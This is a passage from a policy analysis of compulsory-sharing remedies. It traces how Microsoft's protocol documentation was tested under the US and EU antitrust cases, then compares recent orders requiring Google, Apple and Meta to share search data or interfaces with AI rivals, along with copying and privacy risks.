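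The other duty covered communication protocols, the rules for messages between a Windows PC and a Microsoft server, such as those for opening a file stored on the server. Kollar-Kotelly hoped that middleware on rival servers might one day threaten Windows as Netscape had. Microsoft had to license the protocols on reasonable terms, though it could charge royalties and withhold security details. It had never formally documented the protocols, even for its own engineers. They were useful mainly to companies that wanted to replace Microsoft's servers.

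The government underestimated the work involved. In 2000 it had told the court that disclosure would not be a significant burden, because Microsoft "already routinely documents and distributes technical information". The settlement gave Microsoft nine months, and ten technical writers produced more than 5,000 pages by August 2002. The documents did not satisfy the plaintiffs until 2011.

### The technical committee

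The decree created a committee of three independent software experts. The government and Microsoft each chose one member, and those two chose the third. The committee could interview Microsoft's employees, demand information and read the Windows source code, under confidentiality rules. It reported to the government every six months, and Microsoft paid for the committee's offices, salaries and hired engineers. The government could not use the committee's findings directly in court, but it could investigate them itself. The states that had not joined the settlement hired a separate technical expert, who worked closely with the committee.

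At first the plaintiffs focused more on the licence than on the documents. Only four companies had signed up by July 2003, so the plaintiffs pressed for lower royalties and simpler terms. Microsoft took out full-page newspaper advertisements to find more customers. In January 2004 the plaintiffs mentioned a complaint about missing information, and later that year Microsoft began improving the documents to meet a 40-page standard.

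### Building software from the documents

In January 2005 the committee announced a more demanding test, in which its engineers would use the documents to write a small working program for each protocol and file a fault report whenever the text was wrong, ambiguous or incomplete. Writing a program can expose gaps that a reviewer could easily miss. For example, if a document correctly describes two messages but not the order in which a server expects them, a program written from it will not connect.

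The two sides also tried to compare the documents with real network traffic. Microsoft wrote parsers, programs that capture messages as they cross a network and label each part. It then tried to build a tool that would automatically check live traffic against the documents. The project, known as Troika, was supposed to take about a year, but it proved too ambitious and Microsoft cut it back. Such a check can find errors only in features used during the test, and the tens of terabytes of traffic recorded in test laboratories in India and at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond covered only a small share of the protocols.

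By February 2006 the committee had filed more than 1,000 fault reports, and Microsoft had resolved about 300. That month Microsoft let licensees read the Windows source code, and the plaintiffs replaced a system of short deadlines with a 60-day limit for fixing faults that blocked the committee's work.

The Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2006), one of a series in which the plaintiffs and Microsoft each wrote their own part, gives the next results. The committee checked Microsoft's first 58 proposed fixes under the new limit and found that only five fully solved the problem. The rate rose to about 35 percent for the next 17 and, after Microsoft added senior engineers and quality checks, to about 66 percent for the latest 37. The committee also sampled less urgent faults that Microsoft had already marked as closed and found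 that slightly less than a third of the fixes had fully worked. If Microsoft had decided for itself when a fault was closed, its figures would have made the documents look several times better than they were.

### The rewrite and the extensions

Microsoft put Robert Muglia, a senior vice president, in charge of fixing the documentation in 2006. He concluded that repairing the documents one fault at a time would not work and proposed rewriting large parts. The plaintiffs thought his involvement so important that they had the court order Microsoft to keep him on the project. Both sides agreed on a written specification for the new documents, based on one that Microsoft had already negotiated with European regulators. Microsoft would deliver the rewritten documents in stages for the committee to test.

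Microsoft agreed to extend its protocol obligations from November 2007 to November 2009. The plaintiffs could ask for three more years, and Microsoft promised not to object. It also stopped collecting royalties from licensees until the plaintiffs judged the relevant documents substantially complete, so delays in finishing them now cost it a little revenue.

The rewritten documents were clearer, but the set was incomplete. In 2007 Microsoft reported that about 30 protocols were missing. Ten were new, ten supported other protocols, and ten should have been included from the start. The committee's test programs could not have revealed these omissions because they only checked existing documents, so finding them required searching the Windows source code. Microsoft did its own search, one consulting firm reviewed it, and a second firm used automated methods to look for anything both had missed.

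In January 2008 Kollar-Kotelly extended most of the rest of the decree to November 2009 at the request of several states, over the Justice Department's opposition. *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case* (Page and Childers, 2009) reports that she praised Microsoft's cooperation but held that it had not supplied "certifiably complete, accurate, and useable" documents. At the time, more than 900 faults remained unresolved in the rewritten versions, which soon exceeded 25,000 pages. In April 2009 the parties agreed to another extension, to May 2011.

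| Date | Microsoft staff on the documents | Companies with a licence | Licensees selling products |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2003 | 10 | 4 | – |
| June 2007 | about 350 | 41 | 13 |
| Early 2008 | 630 | 47 | 16 |
| April 2011 | more than 400 | 49 | 24 |

The number of staff working on the documents peaked at about 750 in June 2008. The staff figures include people who worked on the documents only part of the time, and the later figures include work for the European programme. The committee's own staff grew from four to 40 by August 2006.

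### What the fault counts measured

In 2009 the committee moved engineers from writing test programs to reading the documents directly, and it found faults faster, as the U.S. Department of Justice had expected. The two sides then agreed that the committee would file no new reports after 1 January 2011, so that Microsoft could clear the backlog before the decree expired. The committee filed far more reports in December than anyone had anticipated. The Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2011), the last in the series, lists 6,018 active faults on 31 December, many times the previous peak. By 15 April the number of faults found by the committee and still awaiting a solution had fallen to 216.

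The committee found more faults in December because it was running out of time and searched harder, not because the documents had become worse. A count of faults depends on how many people search, for how long and by what method, so it is a poor measure of quality unless the examiner also reports the effort. If the committee had published how many hours its engineers spent for each serious fault they found, readers could have judged whether the documents were improving.

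Page and Childers object more broadly to the court's standard, which they think demanded something close to perfection. A software company ships a product with known faults once it is good enough for customers, because delay is expensive. The committee had no customers and could extend any deadline, and Microsoft paid its bills. The plaintiffs also repeatedly revised the standard. Page and Childers would have asked whether Microsoft was solving the problems of developers who used the documents. In June 2008, licensees had reported only 12 of the 1,276 outstanding faults.

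This is a strong objection to the decree's cost, but the figure of 12 is weak evidence that the documents were good. Fewer than 50 companies held licences, and most were not selling products, so few people could complain. Developers who found the documents unusable might also have given up rather than complained. The plaintiffs could learn things from the committee's test programs that they could not learn from complaints, at least until a demanding outside developer started using the documents. The plaintiffs eventually accepted a standard closer to the one Page and Childers wanted. In April 2011 they judged the documents complete and good enough for third parties to use, although some faults remained, and the decree expired on 12 May.

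### The European case

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, ruled in March 2004 that Microsoft had abused its dominant position by tying its media player to Windows and by refusing Sun the information it needed to make its servers work with Windows networks. The Commission fined Microsoft almost €500 million and ordered it to offer Windows without the media player. It also ordered Microsoft to give rivals complete and accurate specifications for the protocols its servers used for file sharing, printing and user accounts. The order covered messages between servers, which the American decree left out, but did not require Microsoft to reveal its source code.

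A monitoring trustee, the British computer scientist Neil Barrett, advised the Commission on whether the specifications were good enough. In November 2005 the Commission threatened Microsoft with fines of up to €2 million a day if it did not improve its documents and prices by mid-December. In July 2006 it fined Microsoft €280.5 million, or €1.5 million a day for 187 days, and threatened €3 million a day from then on. In February 2008 it fined Microsoft another €899 million for charging too much for the information until October 2007. A court later reduced that fine to €860 million.

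Microsoft also appealed against the original decision, and in September 2007 an EU court upheld the disclosure order but struck down part of the trustee's mandate. It ruled that the Commission had no authority to give an outside expert independent powers to enter Microsoft's premises and read its source code, or to make Microsoft pay for the expert. The American committee had those powers because Microsoft had agreed to them in a settlement. A law that relies on outside examiners therefore has to grant their powers explicitly, as the FRONTIER Act does for its auditors and verifiers.

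In October 2007 the European Commission announced that Microsoft was complying. It had assessed whether a software project could be based on the information, provided that Microsoft kept the information up to date and fixed errors as licensees found them. Three months later Judge Kollar-Kotelly found that largely overlapping documents did not meet her standard. The European process took three and a half years to reach a verdict, and the American one took eight and a half. Daily fines probably helped speed up the European process, but the Commission also required less of Microsoft than Kollar-Kotelly did.

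The most important European licensee was Samba, a volunteer project that makes free software for sharing files between Windows and other systems. Its programmers had spent years working out Microsoft's protocols by studying network traffic. In December 2007 a foundation acting for Samba paid Microsoft a one-time fee of €10,000 for the documents, under terms that let the programmers publish their own code but not the documents themselves. Page and Childers expected Samba's questions to improve the documents more than the committee's staff could. Samba's engineers had customers, knew the protocols well and competed directly with Microsoft's servers.

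### What followed in the market

The protocol programme failed to create rivals to Windows. Thousands of companies wrote server software, but by June 2007 only 14 products used the licensed protocols, and Page and Childers thought none of them could become a rival platform. Most licensees wanted narrow functions such as streaming media. Two companies came to the first event Microsoft organised for licensees to test their products with its engineers. When the government asked companies why they had declined a licence, some objected to the royalties or restrictions, some lacked the technical or legal staff, and others said they did not need the protocols because they could use public internet standards or add their own software to Windows PCs. Page and Childers argue that the government should have asked this before the court imposed the duty.

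*Innovation and profitability following antitrust intervention against a dominant platform*, by Thatchenkery and Katila (2023), examines companies whose software ran on Microsoft's platform, in five markets for business software for running computer systems, from 1998 to 2004. Microsoft had dominated some of these markets but not others, so Thatchenkery and Katila compared how companies' results changed in the two groups after the 2001 settlement. Companies in the markets Microsoft had dominated gained an average of 4.2 more patents a year than the others, a large rise when the average company produced five or six. Their return on sales, the share of revenue left as profit, fell by 9.1 percentage points more, according to Vanderbilt Business' *New Antitrust Study Shows Reigning in Big Tech Doesn't Spur Rival Profits* (2023).

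In Harvard Business Review, Katila and Thatchenkery added that the companies did not bring more new products to market and that profits fell most for the most inventive companies. Lower profits can mean that customers got better prices, but if competition had improved much, customers would probably also have seen more new products. The comparison covered only five markets, so other changes in the ones Microsoft had dominated, such as the aftermath of the dot-com crash, could account for part of the difference.

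The study's main period ends in 2004, when only about a dozen companies had licences and the committee had not yet begun testing the documents with working programs. Usable protocol documents therefore can't explain the rise in patents. The decree's other terms are likelier causes. They barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers or software developers for supporting its rivals, so an investor might reasonably have thought it safer to fund a competitor. The published interfaces may have helped too.

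In *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011), the Justice Department credited the decree with increasing innovation and helping to make cloud computing possible. The Department was judging its own work, and it didn't separate the decree's effects from those of faster internet connections or Apple's revival. But Page (2009), in *Section 2 Symposium*, points out that the Department's report on monopoly law had used protocol licensing as an example of a challenging and controversial remedy. Evans, Nichols and Schmalensee took a middle position, arguing that the American remedies struck a reasonable balance between protecting consumers and letting Microsoft compete. Schmalensee had been an expert witness for Microsoft at the trial.

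There is a stronger case that the decree's prohibitions kept the market open to later rivals than that its required documentation did. Google built its early business on public web standards and didn't need Microsoft's protocols. But most of its users reached it through Windows and Microsoft's browser, and without supervision Microsoft might have treated it as it had treated Netscape. The technical committee tested unreleased versions of Windows Vista and Internet Explorer 7 in 2006, so officials could object before Microsoft shipped them. In 2007, after Google complained, Microsoft agreed to let Vista users choose a rival program for searching their own computers. This concession was real but small, and Google abandoned its program four years later. Nobody can know what Microsoft would otherwise have done, so it is plausible but unproved that the decree protected later rivals.

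The documents had their clearest effect on servers, but not until December 2012, when Samba released a version that could manage the user accounts of a Windows network, which had previously required a Microsoft server. Samba's programmers used Microsoft's published documents and tested their work with Microsoft's engineers. Economides and Lianos write that entry into the wider server market was limited. They also call the version of Windows without the media player a commercial failure. Computer makers had seen no reason to install a product that did less for the same price.

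### Conditions for a checkable document

Examiners could check Microsoft's documents by comparing them with Windows, a working system. Engineers can check an AI company's interoperability specification the same way. If an office suite's owner publishes the interface through which outside AI assistants can read and edit documents, an engineer can build an assistant from the specification and see whether it works as well as the owner's. Auditors can check only part of a model's documentation this way. They can rerun a published safety test on the same model, but they need company records to confirm an account of its training data. A judge has since ordered a technical committee for Google, and the committee's work includes checking shared data as well as interfaces.

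A test program could expose badly described protocols, but examiners found the missing ones only in the Windows source code. Similarly, an AI auditor who sees only the incident reports a company has filed can't tell how many it left out. The nearest equivalent of the source code would be the company's internal logs and its list of models in use. The model weights are a poor substitute because engineers can't read a model's behaviour from them as easily as programmers read code. Cryptographic checks might eventually show that logs are unaltered, but Microsoft's examiners had to rely on access and confidentiality rules.

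The committee's right to reject a fix was as important as its right to see the code, and it needed a permanent staff to judge the fixes. Two engineers visiting once a year would have seen only a list of faults marked as closed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier of a very large developer would be more like the committee, since it has to judge the developer's corrective actions, while the annual auditor of a large developer would be more like the visiting engineers.

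Windows also changed slowly enough for its examiners to keep up, though a new server version added ten protocols while Microsoft was rewriting the documentation. AI models and interfaces change much faster, so a specification for them would need automatic tests that run with every update. The company would have to supply those tests along with the documents. Microsoft began building such tests in late 2006, four years after its first 5,000 pages of documentation.

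## Orders to share data and interfaces with AI rivals since 2025

Since 2025 a federal court in Washington has ordered Google to share search data with its rivals, and the European Commission has issued orders about data or interfaces to Google, Apple and Meta. AI companies stand to gain from most of these orders. The Google case most closely resembles Microsoft's, because a judge again had to choose between a forced sale and a duty to share.

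### Why Google kept Chrome

The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google in October 2020, and 38 other states and territories followed. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it the default search engine, on terms that shut out its rivals. It paid Apple alone $20 billion in 2022.

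The plaintiffs wanted Google to sell Chrome, the browser through which Americans make about 20 percent of their searches, and to sell Android if milder measures had not restored competition after five years. Judge Mehta refused both requests on 2 September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) sets out his reasons for leaving Chrome with Google. Case law allowed him to order divestiture only with great caution and only if other remedies would not be enough, and the plaintiffs had not shown that other remedies would fail. Google's illegal contracts explained only part of its dominance, since it had also built a better search engine than its rivals. The contracts had not closed Chrome to competitors, and most Chrome users live outside the United States. Chrome also depends on Google's servers, software and engineers,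 so Mehta expected a sale to be "incredibly messy and highly risky".

Mehta weighed the evidence on a sliding scale, requiring a firmer link between the illegal conduct and the monopoly for more drastic remedies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), he found a stronger link than the one in the Microsoft case. It was strong enough to justify data sharing but not a sale. His ruling is poor evidence that data sharing would restore competition as well as a sale would, because he chose it partly for needing less proof. The sliding scale also makes it hard for any court to order a breakup first, because plaintiffs have to show that milder remedies will fail. The most convincing way to show that is to try them, which took almost 28 years in Bell's case.

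### How generative AI changed the case

When the trial on Google's conduct ended in November 2023, few people used chatbots to search the web, but many did by the remedies hearing in spring 2025. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which accompanied the final judgment on 5 December, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that the remedies had become as much about keeping Google from extending its dominance to generative AI as about helping rival search engines.

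This led Mehta to extend the ban on exclusive deals to Google's Gemini app and its voice assistant, and to make AI companies eligible for Google's data. But he also noted that these companies had more money to compete with than the existing search engines did. That made him more comfortable with letting Google keep paying to be the default, as long as the payments no longer bought exclusivity.

The two sides disagreed about how to define an AI product. The plaintiffs' definition covered anything that uses generative AI, which would have included photo editing and help with writing emails. Google's covered little beyond its own Gemini and Assistant apps. Mehta defined AI products as those with a principal function of answering questions on a wide variety of topics from a broad range of public information. A general chatbot meets that test but a coding tool probably does not, so a company that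 makes only coding tools could not use the judgment to get anything from Google.

### What Google must share in the United States

The judgment lasts six years and gives "Qualified Competitors" three main things.

Google must hand over certain data from its search index, the database of web pages from which it picks results. Rivals get one snapshot, which Mehta meant as a "kick start" for building their own indexes. He limited the plaintiffs' proposal to one snapshot to protect Google's and its rivals' incentives to innovate.

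Google must also share some of its records of what users do, such as which links they click and how long they hover over them. Search engines use these records to judge which results satisfied people, and Google has far more of them than anyone else because it has far more users. Mehta attributed part of that advantage to the illegal contracts.

Google must also sell rivals its search results and text advertisements to show on their own sites, an arrangement called syndication. The licences run for five years on ordinary commercial terms. A competitor may use Google's results for at most 40 percent of its queries in the first year, and the cap falls after that so that no competitor can rely on Google permanently.

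Mehta did not require Google to share its advertising data, because the plaintiffs had not shown how that would increase competition. He also did not require it to offer users a screen for choosing a search engine, and he refused to forbid it from favouring its own products. He did require Google to publicly disclose important changes to its advertising auctions, because it had raised prices through adjustments that advertisers did not notice.

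To qualify, a competitor has to meet security standards, accept regular privacy and security audits, pose no risk to national security, and show that it plans to invest and compete in search or against it. Google wanted competitors to requalify every year, warning that a company could otherwise qualify, drop its plans and keep the data. The plaintiffs called annual checks "unnecessary red tape" and preferred to audit companies that aroused suspicion. Mehta sided with Google, reasoning that an audit comes after the damage. He expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to have little trouble meeting the requirement.

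A technical committee with experts in software engineering, AI and data privacy helps the plaintiffs enforce the judgment, as a similar committee did in the Microsoft case. It advises them on which companies qualify, recommends privacy and security standards, and audits how competitors use syndicated results. Much of its work concerns the companies that receive the data, whereas the earlier committee spent nearly all its time on Microsoft. Someone will still have to check whether Google's click records are complete. This is harder than checking a protocol document, because no outside engineer can build a program that shows which records are missing.

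### The appeals

Both sides have appealed, but neither appeal could lead to a sale of Chrome. The government states in its October brief that the plaintiffs are not challenging the court's refusal to order one.

In *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*, Koenig (2026) reported on 20 October that Google wants the appeals court to overturn both the finding that it broke the law and the duty to help its rivals. Google says that it earned its position by competing well, that a remedy should take away only the market share it gained illegally, and that AI companies should not receive its data. The government answers that courts don't have to measure that share, which nobody could do accurately, and need only choose a reasonable way to undo the harm. To defend including AI companies, it points out that the same court let the Microsoft remedies cover technologies that had played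 no part in the findings against Microsoft. If the court overturns the finding that Google broke the law, all of the sharing duties end.

The government and the states are appealing only Mehta's refusal to ban Google from paying to be the default. He accepted that the payments might weaken the other remedies, since Google can pay phone makers more than any rival can. He allowed them anyway because a ban might have hurt phone makers, carriers and small browser developers. The government argues that under Supreme Court precedent a judge must first secure effective relief and only then consider the effects on outsiders. The states object that Google would stay "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

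This dispute bears on the choice between disclosure and separation because access to a company's technology does not guarantee rivals customers. Bell's rivals could use its patents for free but had no customers, because Bell's own companies bought from its manufacturer, Western Electric. A search engine that uses Google's data to produce equally good results will have a similar problem if nearly every phone still opens Google. Mehta has said he would reconsider banning Google's payments for default placement if competition does not recover.

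In October the two sides jointly asked for oral argument as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not scheduled the argument when the government filed its brief on 21 October.

No rival is publicly known to have received data under the judgment yet. Google asked early in the year to suspend the duty to share data during the appeal, as Verdict's *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case* reported in February. In late October the parties were still arguing about what the judgment requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* describes Google's complaint to the trial court that enforcers were seeking measures beyond what Mehta had intended.

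### Search data under the Digital Markets Act

The European Union imposes a similar duty through its Digital Markets Act of 2022, which sets standing obligations for very large platforms, called gatekeepers. One obligation is to share anonymised search data with rival search engines on fair terms. The Commission does not have to prove that Google broke any law or that illegal conduct explains its dominance, which was the issue that defeated the proposed sale of Chrome.

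Google had to comply from 7 March 2024, and it opened a licensing programme the day before. The trade publication PPC Land, which reviewed the Commission's reasoning in detail, describes its terms. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. Buyers got the data once a quarter, when it was 4.5 months old on average. A full European dataset cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million a quarter, depending on the buyer's revenue.

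Google estimated that its filters removed 30 to 40 percent of all searches but 90 to 100 percent of distinct queries. The percentages differ because a few queries are very common and most are rare. For example, if 650 of 1,000 searches repeat the same 20 queries and the other 350 are each for a different query, a filter that keeps only the popular queries removes 35 percent of searches and 95 percent of distinct queries. A small search engine already receives popular queries often enough to learn from them, but it needs the rare ones that Google's dataset left out.

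In more than two years, Google's programme attracted one licensee, which bought a small sample. Google could describe the programme as compliance even though hardly anyone could use it. The Commission spent most of that time trying to persuade Google to improve it. In March 2025, the Commission asked for one week of Irish search data so it could test the privacy filters itself. It got access in July and found inconsistencies. Google supplied a new version in September, but the accompanying statistics still contained inconsistencies.

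In January 2026 the European Commission began specification proceedings under the Act, in which it sets out in detail what a gatekeeper has to do. The law allows six months for this. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* summarises the terms of the final decision, issued on 16 July. Google must share people's search queries, the results they see, how those results ranked and what people click. Each recipient can get the data for up to five years, almost as fast as Google's own engineers do but no sooner than seven days after the search. Google may charge roughly what the sharing costs it, and may add a margin only in exceptional cases, such as a sale to another very large company.

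| | US judgment | EU decision |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | One snapshot of certain data | Not covered |
| User data | Certain records of queries, clicks and hovering | Queries, views, clicks and rankings, at least seven days old |
| Google's results, for rivals to display | Five-year licences, limited to 40 percent of queries in the first year | Not covered, and recipients may not systematically copy Google's results |
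| Chatbot makers | Eligible if they plan to compete in search or against it | Eligible if the chatbot searches the web |
| Checks on recipients | Annual recertification, regular audits | Audit before access, another within six months, then yearly |
| State in early December 2026 | No reported delivery | Sharing due to begin in January 2027 |

Google opposed including chatbots in the sharing plan, arguing that they are virtual assistants and cannot handle searches by people who only want to reach a particular website. The Commission answered that a chatbot with web access combines a language model that writes the answer with a search component that finds pages to base it on, and that this component crawls, indexes and ranks pages as any search engine does. According to the Commission, Google's chatbots are better at finding web content than ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant because they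 can draw on Google's search records. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) supported the plan as a way to reduce the advantages of scale in search and suggested it as a model for other governments.

To receive the data, a company must have run a search service in the EU for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. It also needs at least 50,000 monthly users there. These conditions exclude lone inventors and small, young companies, the kinds of applicants that benefited most from Bell's free patents. The Commission has a good reason for the conditions, since the data could leak from any extra recipient. But such strict conditions mean that a sharing rule for sensitive data will probably help established challengers more than newcomers.

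The decision carries no fine. Specification proceedings settle how a gatekeeper must comply, and a separate investigation determines whether it has complied (European Commission, 2026). Microsoft's European documents improved under the threat of daily fines, so the decision's effect may depend largely on how quickly the Commission would open such an investigation if Google's data again proved hard to use.

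### Phones and AI assistants

The Act also requires gatekeepers to let other companies' products work with their operating systems as well as their own do. The Commission first spelled out this duty for Apple in March 2025, ordering it to open nine iPhone functions to other makers' devices, including showing notifications on a smartwatch, pairing headphones quickly and sending files to a nearby device. A companion decision set rules for handling developers' requests, such as giving them technical documents and answering on a predictable timetable. Apple challenged the order in the EU's General Court that May.

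Apple's behaviour since then has exposed a weakness in equal-access rules, which a company can satisfy by giving everyone less. Apple delayed live translation on AirPods in the EU until December 2025 and blamed the Act. It also decided to stop iPhones in the EU from passing saved Wi-Fi details to its own watches, so users lost the function and Apple did not have to offer it to rivals. In Economides' model a monopolist gains nothing from worsening its own subsidiary's service, so Apple either believed its privacy warnings or hoped that Europeans would blame the law.

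The July 2026 decision on Android is more directly about AI. Rival assistants on Android phones cannot use many of the system functions that Google's own assistant can. The new measures will let users wake their preferred assistant by voice, as they now can with "Hey Google". That assistant will be able to book a taxi, suggest replies in a chat or answer a question about a place the user has visited, according to the Cyprus Mail's *European Commission imposes new binding rules on Google* (2026). About 60 percent of smartphone users in the EU use Android. The changes are due in July 2027.

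These interoperability specifications should be much easier to check than the search data, because engineers can build software from them and see whether it works, as Microsoft's examiners did. But the security risk is greater, because a hijacked assistant that can act inside other apps can do damage there. The measures include safeguards for privacy and device security, and Google will have some room to argue that a safeguard requires it to refuse a particular rival.

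### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

OpenAI and others offered their AI assistants on WhatsApp through the interface businesses already used to talk to customers, so no new specification was needed. In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed its terms to exclude other companies' general-purpose assistants, leaving Meta AI as the only one. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* reports that the European Commission opened an investigation in December and warned Meta in February that it might act before finishing it. In March Meta let its rivals back in for a fee, which the Commission thought would exclude them just as effectively.

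On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI chatbots until the investigation ends or until June 2029. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reported that Meta could be fined up to 10 percent of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal, and complained that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use for free a service that many European businesses pay for.

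This complaint has some merit. OpenAI can afford a fee, and a network that has to carry its competitors' traffic for free has less reason to improve its business interface. But the Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said that Meta's fee was too high for competitors to sustain, and a supplier that may set any price can exclude rivals without refusing them access. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the full decision, published on 20 October, also rejected Meta's claims that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified the exclusion.

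Under EU law, a dominant company that has never opened a facility usually has to share it only if competitors cannot do without it. The Commission can act more easily against a company that opened a facility and then closed it, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safest never to open a new interface.

Still, this is the quickest result any of the orders has produced. t3n's *ChatGPT zurück auf Whatsapp* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was back on WhatsApp by July, about six months after Meta had shut it out. The Commission only had to compare the terms before and after October 2025, and anyone with a phone could check whether Meta had complied.

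### Nvidia's promise about Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. The worry is that the largest seller of AI chips would own the place where developers choose their models and often the hardware to run them. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, turned down $500 million from Nvidia the year before and has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

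In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive (Huang, 2026) promises that developers will not need Nvidia's chips to build on or deploy through the platform, and that the platform will keep supporting competing chips and clouds. The promise covers access but not equal quality, which is the concern in the economics of foreclosure. Nvidia could keep every rival chip on the platform and still make its own chips the first choice in each menu, release software for new models on its own hardware a few weeks early, or take longer to fix faults on other hardware. Nobody outside the company has a right to check whether it does any of this.

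Some of it would be visible anyway. Much of Hugging Face's software is open source, so a competing chip maker such as AMD could read the code and time the same model on its own hardware before and after the takeover. But rankings, engineers' priorities and records of which company runs which model on whose chips stay inside the platform. Nvidia could also learn a great deal about its competitors' customers from those records, which resembles the FTC staff's worry about cloud companies.

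The Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to the Reuters report in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. It has also looked at Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Such inquiries are routine and often lead to nothing. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia still expected to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027.

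Separation is easiest to impose during a merger review. Hugging Face still has its own staff, servers and accounts, so officials could block the deal without splitting a working company, and the practical objections to selling Chrome would not apply. If they would rather accept Nvidia's promise, they could write it into a binding settlement with an examiner, response times and a test for equal performance. Nvidia's pledge in a blog post has none of these terms, and the company can change it.

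### The risk that rivals copy

The main risk of opening a model or its data is that competitors may copy it, and the size of that risk depends on what the company has to open. Anyone who downloads a model's weights has a copy that the developer cannot take back. Access through an interface gives a rival only the model's answers, but the rival can train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. In 2023 researchers at Stanford trained a small open model, Alpaca, on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated for less than $500. In their early tests, Alpaca behaved quite similarly to the OpenAI model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

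No law had forced OpenAI or Anthropic to open anything in these cases. A developer that sells answers to the public already risks distillation. An order to serve rivals on equal terms would add to that risk mainly if it stopped the developer from closing accounts it caught copying, and an order can easily preserve that power. This reasoning does not apply to compulsory publication of weights, but none of the orders issued since 2025 requires it.

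A rival with enough of Google's search results could copy them instead of building its own search engine. The American cap on syndication and the limit of one index snapshot are meant to prevent this. The European decision bans systematic copying, as well as using the data to train general-purpose AI models, build advertising profiles or improve unrelated services. It also requires recipients to keep the data separate from their other data.

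A ban on copying works only if somebody can detect a breach. In late 2010, Google engineers tested for copying by inventing about 100 nonsense queries and planting an unrelated page as the top result for each. Within weeks, Microsoft's Bing returned the same pages for seven to nine of them. Microsoft replied that it learned from the clicks of people who had agreed to share them, as one signal among many. A supplier could plant similar decoys in a shared dataset. They would expose a search engine that repeats Google's results, but would be much less useful for proving that a company had trained a language model on the data, because training mixes it with trillions of words from elsewhere.

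Copying could also reduce investment, depending on the type of data. Google has to spend money specifically on crawling the web and maintaining its index, so a permanent duty to share fresh copies would weaken its reason to do so. Click records, however, accumulate as people use the service, and Google would keep collecting them to improve its own results. Neither the American nor the European order requires Google to reveal its ranking algorithms. The Commission concludes that Google keeps every incentive to innovate, but this is slightly overstated because Google will gain less from each improvement that attracts more users. A modest loss of incentive seems acceptable, but only if rivals can use the data.

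### The risk to users' privacy

People type things into search boxes that they would not tell a friend. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers for researchers, replacing each name with a number. New York Times reporters soon traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia, because all her searches were listed under that number and some mentioned her town and her relatives.

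To address this weakness, the European measures require Google to remove usernames, internet addresses and exact times, so that recipients cannot easily tell which queries came from the same person. Google must then remove queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names, street addresses and passwords. Finally, it must make details less precise until every user belongs to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Ninety-five percent of users will be in groups of at least 29,000.

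Google's old rule would have removed the query "ferry Rostock bicycle ticket" from the shared data unless 30 signed-in people had typed exactly those words. The new rule can keep it because each word is common and thousands of people in the same region search in the same language. The rare queries that help rivals most are also the most likely to identify someone, so any rule that keeps more of them increases the privacy risk.

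Google told Politico in April that its security team took less than two hours to undo the proposed protections and link searches, some on subjects as sensitive as pregnancy, to named users. If that is right, it is serious, but Google tested the April draft, and the Commission later revised the measures with the help of an outside testing report. Google also asked for 60 more days to develop a better method and 30 for independent testing. The Commission refused because the Act sets a six-month deadline and allows no extension. Three more months would have been a short delay to protect a dataset that nobody can recall once it leaks, though after two years of slow and incomplete answers from Google, the Commission had some reason to suspect another delay.

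During the public consultation, Google urged more than 60 outside parties to respond, and it confirmed to the Commission that it had paid several respondents to take part. This makes its warnings harder to assess. The paid respondents' arguments may still be correct, but the number of critical submissions is weak evidence of how widespread the concern was.

The Commission relies on contracts for the rest of the protection. Recipients may not try to identify anyone, pass the data on or combine it with other datasets, and independent auditors must confirm that they comply. Contractual protection is weaker than the technical steps because it depends on every recipient's security and honesty for up to five years. The Commission will review the measures every two years and can reopen them if new evidence shows that the anonymisation fails. In the United States, much depends on the standards that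 the technical committee recommends and on Mehta's yearly check that each recipient should still receive the data.

### What the first results can show

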